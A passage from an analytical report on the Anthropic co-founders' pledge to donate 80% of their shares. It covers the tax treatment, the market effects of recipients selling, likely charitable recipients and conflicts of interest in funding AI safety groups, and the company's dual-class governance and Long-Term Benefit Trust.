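| Sells, pays the full tax, and gives the rest in a later year | $5.9 billion | $10.1 billion |

So giving the shares directly is best for charities. They would receive about $3 billion more than from a carefully planned sale and almost $6 billion more than from a careless one.

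By contrast, the $16.0 billion deduction for giving the shares is worth very little to him. If his income is $300 million a year, he can deduct only 30% of that, or $90 million, each year. That comes to $540 million over the year of the gift and the five that follow. The other $15.4 billion, about 97% of the total, expires.

He can't solve this by selling all of his remaining 48.1 million shares. They are worth $4.0 billion, and the extra income would let him deduct only another $1.2 billion. To use the whole $16.0 billion deduction, he would need about $53 billion of income over six years, more than twice the value of everything he owned before the gift. Spreading the donation over 20 years would give him more years to use deductions, but his income would still limit how much he could deduct each year.

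A private foundation would be somewhat worse for tax. The annual limit would fall from $90 million to $60 million, and the foundation would owe about $222 million on its gain if it sold all the shares at $83. Those costs are small for a donor on this scale, so control, privacy and speed should matter more in choosing a route.

Since most of the deduction expires anyway, the founder would also lose little by giving to organisations whose donors can't claim one. Under US law, donors pay no tax on the gain when they give shares to social welfare groups, known as 501(c)(4) organisations, or when the groups sell those shares. These groups can lobby without the limits that charities face, and can do some election campaigning. Yvon Chouinard's family gave nearly all of the clothing company Patagonia to such a group in 2022. The founders also haven't said whether a gift like this would count as "philanthropic"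 under the pledge.

A founder saves the $5.9 billion in tax only if he would otherwise have sold the shares. If he kept them until he died, nobody would pay federal income tax on the gain up to that date, because heirs and charities are treated as having acquired inherited stock at its value when the owner died. His estate could also deduct everything it left to charity, with no percentage limit. The tax system therefore gives the founders good reason to donate shares rather than cash, but little reason to do it soon.

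### What happens when the recipients sell

The seven pledges total about 1.35 billion shares, or about a tenth of the 13.4 billion outstanding. Anthropic and the founders sold 1.127 billion shares in the November offering, including the banks' extra shares. That was one of the largest share sales ever, and the recipients would eventually have to sell even more stock. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that 857 million shares changed hands on the first day of trading, so the pledges are about one and a half times that day's volume.

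Large holders usually sell gradually to avoid pushing the price down. If ordinary trading levels off at 100 million shares a day and the recipients limit their sales to a tenth of that, they will need 135 trading days, or a little over six months. At 50 million a day, they will need just over a year. They could also hire banks to arrange one large sale, as Anthropic did in November, but would probably have to accept a discount. Novaknown reported that orders for the November offering reached about six times the number of shares available, which suggests that investors would buy a lot of stock at once. However, investors in popular offerings often ask for more shares than they want because they expect to get only some of them.

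Many other holders will be free to sell before the founders are. MarketWatch columnist Michael Kramer counted about 1.6 billion shares that could reach the market by early February, including 315 million that employees and other insiders could sell on the first day. He counted another 1.7 billion that could follow after the annual results. Kramer argues that so much new supply may push the price down over the next year. SpaceX also had a staged lock-up when it went public in June. People Fortune (2026) interviewed about it said the stages were meant to keep billions of shares from reaching the market at once, which one of them thought "could be catastrophic to the share price".

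Kramer's argument is too simple as a forecast. A founder's gift creates no new shares and doesn't change Anthropic's profits, and the release dates are public, so investors who expect heavy selling in May can lower what they are willing to pay now. In a 2001 study of 1,948 lock-ups, the economists Laura Field and Gordon Hanka found that share prices fell by only about 1.5% on average, relative to the market, in the three days around the expiry. The companies they studied were far smaller than Anthropic, and probably few had owners who had promised to give away a tenth of the stock. But investors have known about this pledge since January, and they can infer much less about a company's prospects from a charity's sale than from a founder's sale for his own benefit.

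Employee gifts differ because Anthropic matches them with its own shares, which dilutes the other owners. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported that the company recorded a large non-cash expense for its charitable programme.

If the recipients' selling lowered the average price they got by about 10%, from $83 to $75, charities would receive about $101 billion instead of $112 billion. The Public Benefit Fund would also be worth almost $7 billion less for as long as the price stayed down.

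Ordinary market swings could matter more. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Anthropic closed at $81.91 on November 24 and traded at $109.92 on the afternoon of December 2. Selling 192.5 million shares would bring $15.8 billion at the lower price and $21.2 billion at the higher one. Nobody could sell that many in an afternoon, but the $5.4 billion difference is nearly as large as the tax a founder avoids by giving shares instead of selling them.

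The same donation could be valued in three ways. The founder's deduction uses the share price on the day of the gift and doesn't change if the stock later falls. The charity receives whatever the shares bring when it or its donor-advised fund sells them. Press reports may use the price on the day they were written. Counting shares is a more reliable way to track the pledge until they are sold.

### Giving quickly or waiting

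The best financial reason to act quickly is that nearly all the money is in one stock. Charities that sell the shares can spend the money or spread it across many investments. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had held on to theirs. A charity with a budget to meet is usually less able to take that risk than a founder who will still have billions.

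Giving quickly also protects charities if donors later change their minds, and it fits Amodei's forecast of early job losses. Adam Nash, chief executive of Daffy, told Pollard he expects people in AI to give sooner than earlier donors did because they already see AI's effects. Daffy makes its money from donor-advised funds, so Nash has reason to be hopeful, but his argument makes sense.

The usual argument for waiting is that the shares may rise in value. Moadel reported an average analyst price target of $131.09 and no sell recommendations among the 17 analysts he counted, but this is weak evidence because analysts recommend buying far more often than selling. Still, a founder who knows the company well could reasonably expect its shares to do better than most investments.

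Whether it is better to give now or later depends on both the stock's growth and changes in how much good a dollar can do. Suppose a founder could give $1 billion now or hold the stock for five years while it grows by 10% a year, to $1.61 billion. If the good a dollar can do falls by 5% a year, the later gift will achieve as much as $1.25 billion would today, so waiting would do more good. If it falls by 15% a year, the later gift will achieve only as much as $715 million would today. At 10% growth, the break-even decline is about 9% a year.

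Founders may also learn which causes matter most, and charities may need time to grow before they can use billions of dollars. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Rushing can waste a lot of money, and a 1% mistake would cost each of these founders about $160 million.

But most of these are reasons to delay selling the shares or making grants, and a founder can give the shares away before doing either. He could put all 192.5 million into a donor-advised fund or foundation as soon as the lock-up allows, keep some invested if he expects the price to rise, and take a few years to choose recipients. Charity would then get any later growth, and he could no longer take the money back. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna,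 have already done something similar. Their spokesperson said they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it personally, according to Pollard.

The remaining reasons to delay the gift itself are mostly about the founder's freedom to invest in companies, support political causes, or change their mind. Keeping control of Anthropic is a weaker reason, because most of the founders' votes come from their special share, which has no economic value, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

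Even if the founders give their shares early, the money can then sit in a fund for decades. A founder could prevent this by setting a date by which the fund or foundation must spend everything. US law requires very little spending. If Amodei gave the $5.7 billion of stock that comes free in May to a new foundation, and its value stayed the same, the foundation would have to pay out only about $180 million by the end of 2028.

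## Who may receive the money

The seven co-founders haven't named a recipient for any of the $112 billion they have pledged. Their past gifts and friendships suggest that a lot of it will go to health in poor countries and to AI safety, meaning work to prevent AI from causing serious harm. But the only upcoming gift by a founder that anyone has announced will go to a savings programme for American children.

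### What the founders have supported

Dario Amodei has left the best record of how he thinks about charity. He began giving to organisations in poor countries in 2006. In *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, he explained how he chose where to send $10,000 while he was a graduate student. He narrowed the choice to VillageReach, which worked to get vaccines to children, and Stop TB, which gave governments money to treat tuberculosis.

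GiveWell, which published the post, estimated that VillageReach prevented an infant's death for about $545 and that Stop TB, which mostly treated adults, prevented a death for $150 to $750. Amodei thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, so by his values Stop TB did two to three times as much good per dollar.

He gave the money to VillageReach anyway. Its work had fewer steps that could go wrong, and he could check most of them, from vaccine delivery to the refrigerators that kept the vaccines cold. He also thought that his gift would matter more to a small charity, and that rewarding careful work would encourage other charities to do the same.

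Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, had circulated the post's comparison between adult and infant deaths along with other "insane beliefs" he attributed to people at Anthropic. The comparison is open to dispute, and some readers disputed it in 2010. But Amodei did not act on it, and gave his $10,000 to the charity that vaccinated infants.

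The table sets out what is publicly known about each founder's interests.

| Co-founder | Evidence of charitable interests |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Gifts to health charities in poor countries since 2006, and 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, with no public list of final recipients |
| Daniela Amodei | A seat on GiveWell's board |
| Jared Kaplan | An interest since his student days in finding the causes where money does the most good |
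| Jack Clark | A job as Anthropic's head of public benefit, according to a photo caption with Pollard's article |
| Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah | Little public evidence of particular causes |

Daniela Amodei's role at GiveWell is the strongest current tie between a founder and a particular charity. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated May 2025) lists her as a director. In a GiveWell board paper, a member named Daniela, presumably Amodei, welcomes a goal of raising $500 million by 2025. Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press in June that the co-founders see philanthropy as part of how Anthropic should be run (Gamboa 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*).

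The gift to American children would go to Trump Accounts, tax-favoured investment accounts that Congress created in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and donors can add money for other children. The computer maker Michael Dell and his wife, Susan, have promised $6.25 billion, enough to give 25 million children $250 each. Pollard reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that a co-founder would donate, but did not name the co-founder or give an amount.

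A donor who wanted to save as many lives as possible would probably not choose this programme. A gift of $1 billion would put $250 into each of 4 million accounts. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) estimates, using GiveWell's numbers, that the funder's previous gifts of about $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations saved over 100,000 lives, or roughly one for every $10,000.

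The founder may have other aims. The accounts hold shares in American companies, so they give children a small stake in any boom, which fits Amodei's worry that a few owners will collect all the gains. The programme is also a favourite of the Trump administration, which has fought with Anthropic over the military's use of its AI. A donation might improve relations. Without knowing who is giving or how much, outsiders can't say which reason matters more.

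### Ties to effective altruism

Effective altruists have given most of their money to global health, animal welfare, and preventing disasters, including any that advanced AI might cause.

Several of the founders have long been close to the movement. Dario Amodei took Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge as a student, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. GiveWell (2012) compiled notes of a conversation with him and seven other people, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who later became well-known AI safety researchers.

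Anthropic's founders also have a family connection to effective altruism. The Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky* says that Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, was once Dario Amodei's roommate and married Daniela Amodei in 2017. Karnofsky later helped run Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of effective altruist causes. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policies.

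Dario Amodei now denies being affiliated with effective altruism, according to Stock (2026) in *Effective Altruism's big payday*. She also recounts a former employee's story that an interviewer at Anthropic asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, but couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer, and he resigned before he received any shares. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that Anthropic cared early on about what its staff would do with their money.

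Whether Amodei calls himself an effective altruist probably matters less than whether he still chooses charities as he did in 2010. If he does, organisations with measurable results in poor countries should benefit. Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) suggests the founders' ties could also lead them to give large sums to AI safety groups, and raises the question of how much will be left for San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

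Some effective altruists expect the money to benefit a stranger cause, the welfare of AI systems. One forum commenter expected the founders to take the possible welfare of AI systems seriously and thought other donors would mostly ignore it, but he was unsure whether the founders would mainly help AI systems or people and animals. The founders haven't announced any such plan, but effective altruists often look for causes that few others will fund.

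Critics object to so much money being given according to the ideas of effective altruism. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, regrets that the listing has enriched so many of the movement's followers. Olson reports that the Trump White House has attacked the movement's interest in animals and its comparisons between the lives of present and future people.

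Stock's more practical objection is that people who judge actions by their results can easily convince themselves that whatever suits them is for the general good. She cites critics who say effective altruists have justified buying mansions as a way to attract rich donors. Her argument applies well to a pledge without a deadline, because a founder could sincerely decide every year that his shares will do more good if he keeps them a little longer. But judging by results doesn't always produce excuses. It also led donors to the health programmes behind Coefficient Giving's estimate of 100,000 lives.

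### The fund and the employee match

News stories often combine the founders' pledge with two other sources of money. Anthropic has put shares into its Public Benefit Fund, and it matches shares that employees give to charity. The table values all of this stock at the $83 offering price. The employee figures are estimates by the news site TechCrunch, as reported by Canelakes.

| Source | Who gives up the value | Shares | Value at $83 |
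|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | The seven co-founders | 1,348 million | $112 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | All Anthropic shareholders | 847 million | $70 billion |
| Employees' own pledges | Employees who take part | about 242 million | $20 billion |
| Company match | All Anthropic shareholders | about 558 million | $46 billion |

TechCrunch's widely repeated estimate of $156 billion for Anthropic's charitable commitments doesn't include the founders' pledge. It was based on a share price of about $95, which put the fund at $80 billion, the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion. At the same price, the founders' pledge would add about $128 billion, for a total of about $284 billion.

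These figures roughly agree with Anthropic's statement that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The fund holds 5% of the fully diluted shares, the founders' pledge covers 8%, and the employees' pledges and the match come to about 4.7%, for a total of about 17.7%. The gap may be due to rounding, or employees may have pledged more than TechCrunch estimates.

Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, so the fund's 846.8 million shares are still under the company's control. Anthropic says it chose a limited liability company instead of a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people. It mentions workers who lose out to AI as possible recipients. It hasn't said when the fund will pay out anything.

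The board can also add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% that Anthropic's value rises above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the next increase could come at about $124.50 a share. On December 4 the stock reached $124.17, 33 cents short. At $124.50, 2% of the company would be worth roughly $46 billion.

The board doesn't have to add those shares, and Anthropic hasn't yet published the detailed rules, which may, for example, require the price to stay above the threshold for some time. It's also unclear whether the following step would come at $166, which is another 50% of the baseline, or at $186.75, which is 50% above the previous step.

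The founders shouldn't get credit for the whole fund. They own about a tenth of Anthropic, so dilution costs them roughly $7 billion at the offering price. Other shareholders bear the remaining $63 billion of the fund's cost.

The employee programme is older. About half of Anthropic's staff take part, and Canelakes reported that the company gives three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. A donation of $1 million of stock therefore brings charity $4 million if it comes from an early employee and $2 million if it comes from a recent hire.

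TechCrunch's totals work out to an average match of about 2.3 to 1. If these are the only two rates, roughly 65% of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher one. Most of the money therefore comes from people who joined early, when the shares were cheap and the company attracted more people with ties to effective altruism.

Shareholders also pay for the match, as The Information pointed out. The match would use about 558 million new shares, or 3% of the fully diluted total after the offering. A shareholder with $10,000 of Anthropic stock would lose about $300, unless the share price already reflected the new shares.

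Investors could reasonably complain that they would rather choose their own charities. Anthropic can answer that the programme helped it hire people it wanted, much as a high salary would have, and that it described the terms in its filing before anyone bought shares in the offering. Buyers in November therefore have a weaker complaint than if the company had started the match afterwards.

The company also gives smaller sums in cash, none of which counts toward the founders' pledge. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $50 million to a fund for nonprofits around San Francisco. It is spending another $150 million on Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits for a year to help the organisations use AI. Gamboa reported that at least 400 of these organisations will each get $10,000 and free use of Claude. The program may help them,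 but it also trains their workers to use Anthropic's product.

### How much charities can absorb

In 2010 Amodei liked VillageReach partly because it was small enough for his donation to make a difference. His pledge is now worth about $16 billion, 1.6 million times his gift to VillageReach, and few charities of any kind could spend even a tenth of it well.

GiveWell is an obvious candidate because it researches health programmes in poor countries and directs donors' money to the ones it considers most cost-effective. It raised $616 million in 2025, 49% more than the year before, but directed only $427 million to programmes. GiveWell seems to have found it easier to raise money than to find programmes to fund, though the gap doesn't prove that it ran out of good ones, since some donations arrive late in the year and others pay for staff.

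GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants in the first half of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. GiveWell thinks its total for the year is likely to approach or exceed $1 billion, and it is working toward several times that. If the founders gave away their $112 billion evenly over 20 years, they would give $5.6 billion a year, roughly five or six times what GiveWell is likely to grant in 2026.

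Coefficient Giving, the funder set up by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, made the $1 billion commitment. Last December it promised $175 million for 2026 to GiveWell's recommendations. By July it had raised its commitment to $1 billion, and said it expected much more money for this kind of work from other donors. Coefficient Giving has directed over $8 billion across all its causes since 2014, or less than $700 million a year on average. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organisation might grow a lot, but that he didn't expect it to dominate and saw plenty of room for others.

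Giving here can be limited because researchers need time to study each programme and the best programmes are fully funded first. A forum post, *givewell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, argues that donations to GiveWell will still do a great deal of good but may take longer to reach people. The delay matters most to large donors, who often plan to spend a certain amount each year.

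GiveDirectly can probably grow faster, because it just sends cash to poor households and lets them decide how to use it. But recipients need mobile phones to get the money. GiveDirectly sells phones for about $15, which it usually deducts from the first payment. Pollard reported that GiveDirectly has raised investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones.

If it gave $1,000 each to a million households, half of which had no phone, the transfers would cost $1 billion and the phones only $7.5 million. Delivering half a million phones to remote villages, signing people up and catching fraud would be much harder than paying for the phones. Even so, the founders could give away a lot of money quickly through cash transfers if they were willing to accept less good per dollar than GiveWell thinks its best health programmes achieve.

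Smaller causes could be overwhelmed sooner. Some observers expect groups like Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, to gain most. The group's executive director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, told Pollard he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal causes, with midsize donors playing a large part. He also said effective altruists have learned not to depend heavily on a single funder. Many learned this when Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune disappeared.

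So far nobody is counting on the money. GiveDirectly's chief executive, Nick Allardice, said he was cautiously optimistic. The pledge doesn't name any recipients, so a charity can't sensibly hire a thousand people on the basis of it. The founders could do a lot to help charities prepare by saying now which causes they intend to support and roughly how much they will give each year.

### Would AI fortunes add $37 billion a year?

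Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known estimate of how much AI wealth may go to charity. In a May blog post, she calculated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, equal to 6% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025.

Pollard called this napkin math. Any such estimate depends on what the companies are worth, how many people keep their promises and how quickly they give. The largest known commitments are one check on whether $37 billion is plausible.

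At the offering price, the founders' pledge, the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match are worth $248 billion together. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI owns 26% of that company, which Olson valued at about $130 billion in October. That brings the total to $378 billion. The table shows how much would reach charities each year if the owners gave away 5% or 10% of it annually. (For simplicity, the total neither grows nor shrinks after the first year's giving begins.)

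| Scenario | Total | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives as promised | $378 billion | $19 billion | $38 billion |
| The founders give half of what they pledged | $322 billion | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| They give half, and Anthropic's stock also halves | $226 billion | $11 billion | $23 billion |

So $37 billion a year is possible only if donors keep their promises and give away about a tenth of the total every year, twice the legal minimum for a private foundation. Ransohoff may have counted more donors, such as employees of other AI companies, which would make her figure easier to reach.

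She also made her estimate before Anthropic announced its fund and before the listing raised the value of everyone's shares. At the late-May Series H price, the founders' pledge, the employees' pledges and the match were worth about $126 billion. Adding OpenAI's foundation at its October value would have brought the total to around $256 billion, and donors would have had to give away 14% of that a year to reach $37 billion.

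The word "intended" also matters, because donated shares can sit in a fund for years. For a charity planning next year's budget, $11 billion to $19 billion is a more sensible guess than $37 billion, and even that range may be too high for 2027 because of the lock-up.

### Paying the people who check AI companies

Giving to AI safety groups creates a conflict of interest that giving to malaria charities doesn't. A founder who gave away 80% of their shares would still own about $4 billion of Anthropic stock, and the groups' work could affect its price. Some groups test models for dangerous abilities, some lobby for new laws, and some pay for journalism about AI.

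A group that tests Claude and hopes for a grant from a founder next year might soften a critical report without being asked. A lobbying group with the same hope might prefer rules that Anthropic can easily afford and smaller rivals can't. A testing organisation with a budget of $30 million could run for a year on less than 0.03% of the pledge, so the founders could become the main funders of much of this field almost without intending to.

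Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, says something like this has already happened. In a thread on X, Bass (2026) claimed that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, depends on funders whose wealth is mostly Anthropic stock. He said Dustin Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures Foundation, and that their value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to over $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass also claimed that the same funders support the Tarbell Center, which he accused of placing alarming articles about AI in major publications. He concluded that METR is in effect on Anthropic's payroll and called for a congressional investigation.

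Part of this is plausible. Anthropic's valuation rose nearly 16-fold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, so a stake could well have grown about 15-fold, though dilution would have slowed its growth slightly. Moskovitz's spokesperson has confirmed that the stake went to a nonprofit but did not name it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, though. Bass describes money passing from an investor's foundation through other organisations to METR, but shows no payment from Anthropic. METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models. An evaluator can also have a reason to publish bad news about Anthropic, because nobody will trust its work if it never does.

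Bass does identify a weakness in one common safeguard. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their stake so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. But a foundation that keeps the shares will have more to give when Anthropic does well, so its grantees still have an interest in the company's success. The foundation can remove most of that interest by selling the shares. The founders' pledge is more than 14 times as large as the stake Bass describes, so how long recipients hold the shares will matter much more.

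GiveWell uses another safeguard, recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest stays out of the decision. In 2025 two members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also ran charities that GiveWell supported. Neil Buddy Shah led the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action. GiveWell disclosed that Daniela Amodei takes no part in its board's decisions about Shah, Bahl or their organisations. It also noted that the trustees choose only some of Anthropic's directors and don't choose her.

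That rule works for a few people and a known list of grants. It would work less well if the founders gave GiveWell billions. If GiveWell then sent $100 million to a charity run by one of the trustees, the charity would depend partly on money from the people whose company the trustee is supposed to oversee, even if no founder took part in the decision. GiveWell granted the charity $10.4 million in 2022 and recommended another $15.1 million in 2024. The trust could avoid the problem by choosing trustees whose employers don't seek grants from the founders.

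Political spending has weaker limits. Anthropic says nobody will use the Public Benefit Fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, but the founders have made no such promise about their own shares. The company has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes rightly calls this policy spending rather than charity, and a founder who made a similar gift should say so if they counted it toward the 80%.

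Bella DeVaan, who studies billionaires' giving at the Institute for Policy Studies, thinks safeguards chosen by the donors don't address the real problem. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told Gamboa. She argues that the public should decide what AI companies owe to society, and that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. Publicly funded testers would not need to worry about upsetting a founder, though they might worry about upsetting a government. Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration shows that governments have interests of their own.

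Daniela Amodei's answer to Gamboa was that Anthropic keeps its research and business teams separate and wants to publish what its researchers find, even when the news about AI is bad. This is to the company's credit, but it only helps with research that Anthropic does itself. An outside group still doesn't know whether it will lose next year's budget if it publishes a critical report.

There is also a good argument for letting the founders pay. They know more about AI's dangers than almost any other rich donors, and many of the groups they might support want laws that would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors. If everyone with a stake in AI gave nothing, the field would lose much of its likely funding when the technology was advancing fastest.

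The founders could keep most of that benefit and reduce the conflict. They could give the money for AI safety to an independent grantmaker that has other large donors, require it to sell the shares promptly, and commit several years of funding in advance with no say over which groups receive the money. The grantmaker could publish every grant to a group that tests AI or lobbies on it. The founders couldn't use their own expertise to choose these groups, but they could still use it in the rest of their giving.

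Relying on Anthropic's employees instead would only partly solve the problem. Hundreds of separate donors can't easily act together to punish a group, and some may disagree with their bosses. But their donations come from the same stock, and many of them will still own a lot of it when the groups they fund publish their next reports on Claude.

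## How far the pledge would reduce the founders' wealth and power

If the seven co-founders keep their promise in full, they will give away about 8% of Anthropic, worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, and still have about $4 billion each. They will also keep a majority of the general shareholder vote, because most of their votes don't depend on how much stock they own. The donations would barely change the distribution of American wealth.

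### What the founders would have left

Based on their September holdings, the founders would give away 1,348 million shares and keep 337 million, worth $28 billion. The donated shares would be 8% of the fully diluted share count in June, or a little over 7% of the larger count after the listing.

After giving away four-fifths of their shares, each founder would still have $4 billion. That is more than the $3.7 billion Forbes estimated each had when Amodei published his essay, before the Series G. It is also about 20 times what the average household in the richest 0.1% of Americans owns, which is a little over $200 million according to *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026).

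Because the founders pledged a percentage, the amount they owe grows with their wealth, which matters in the future Amodei worries about. If Anthropic issued no more shares and reached the $30 trillion valuation he imagined for AI companies, the founders together would owe charity almost $2.2 trillion, and each would keep about $78 billion.

### The pledge compared with national wealth

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much each group of households owns. It combines quarterly totals for the whole economy with a detailed household survey it carries out every three years, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

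Ensign and Lahart reported that Americans owned nearly $186 trillion at the end of June. The richest 1% had 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share since records began in 1989, and the poorest half had 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The table compares the pledge with these totals.

| Group | Wealth | The $112 billion pledge as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
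| All American households | $186 trillion | 0.06% |
| Richest 1% | about $60 trillion | 0.19% |
| Richest 0.1% | about $28 trillion | 0.4% |
| Poorest half | about $4.3 trillion | 2.6% |

If the richest 1% lost $112 billion, their share of national wealth would fall from 32.5% to about 32.4%. A good day on the stock market could easily make up the loss. The richest 0.1% alone gained $14.5 trillion between the end of 2019 and June 2026, an average of $112 billion every 18 days. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the wealth of the top 0.1% more than doubled over that time, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%.

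These are estimates, and share prices have moved since June, but the pledge is so small compared with the totals that no plausible correction would matter. Seven people can't do much on their own to change a country's distribution of wealth. If every household in the top 0.1% gave away 80% of its wealth, the total would be about $22 trillion, or 200 times as much as the Anthropic founders would give.

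The effect also depends on who gets the money. If $112 billion were split equally among the poorer half of American households, each would get roughly $1,700. Spending it on vaccines and malaria nets in Africa would probably do far more good per dollar, but it would not increase the savings or political influence of Americans who had lost jobs to AI. The founders' past giving suggests that much of the money will go abroad, which may be the best use of it but would not address the danger that Amodei described.

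### One share with half the votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
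| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few matters | None |
| F | The Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the board | None |

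The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. The founders decide by majority how to vote it. If they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Public shareholders therefore have little say "regardless of how they vote", as Anthropic warns in its S-1.

To stay in the LLC, a founder needs to keep only 2% of the Class A stock they owned when Anthropic listed, as Sataua reported. For Dario Amodei, that minimum is about 4.7 million shares, worth roughly $390 million at $83 a share. If he gave away 80% of his stock, he would still have about ten times the minimum.

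The Class F share disappears only after the LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Three founders could therefore preserve it with about $1.2 billion of stock between them, less than 0.1% of the company.

The founders also own about 22% of the Class A shares, which give them about another 11% of the general vote. Giving away 80% of their stock would reduce their combined vote from about 61% to about 52%, so they would still win any general vote on which they all agreed. They might also keep the votes on the shares they give away, since Amodei still votes the 4.6 million shares he has put into donor-advised funds.

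Many technology founders have more votes than their shares would normally give them. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. But a founder's extra votes usually come with particular shares, and he loses them when he sells those shares or gives them away. Mark Zuckerberg would eventually lose control of Meta if he gave away enough of his stock. Anthropic's founders won't have to choose between giving away stock and keeping control until they have given away almost everything.

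This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks for profit. In the S-1, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters article that KSL published as *Who controls powerful AI?*. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the general worry in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run it, his offer was so high that their duty to shareholders would have required them to sell.

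Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation already gives its directors more freedom to refuse such an offer. The Class F share goes further by giving seven particular people control of the shareholder vote. Other shareholders can't outvote them, even if they prove to be poor stewards.

### The trust's check on the founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main limit on the founders' power. It elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders can elect the other three with their Class F share. Since a board can normally dismiss a chief executive, the trust's directors could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei against the other founders' wishes. Very few founders of large companies have accepted a check like this.

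Anthropic says it designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in October, and its members choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members are Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

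The trust's power has grown. At first it could choose only one of Anthropic's five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its share was due to rise to three of five as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain important board decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in a Swiss business magazine, reported that the trust can now also stop company decisions.

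But the trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. One of its four directors is a "designated" director, subject to different rules, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If the trust names somebody to that seat, or removes the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and let Anthropic's employees decide by vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors in that role, but Anthropic is using an exemption for companies controlled by one shareholder, in this case the trust.

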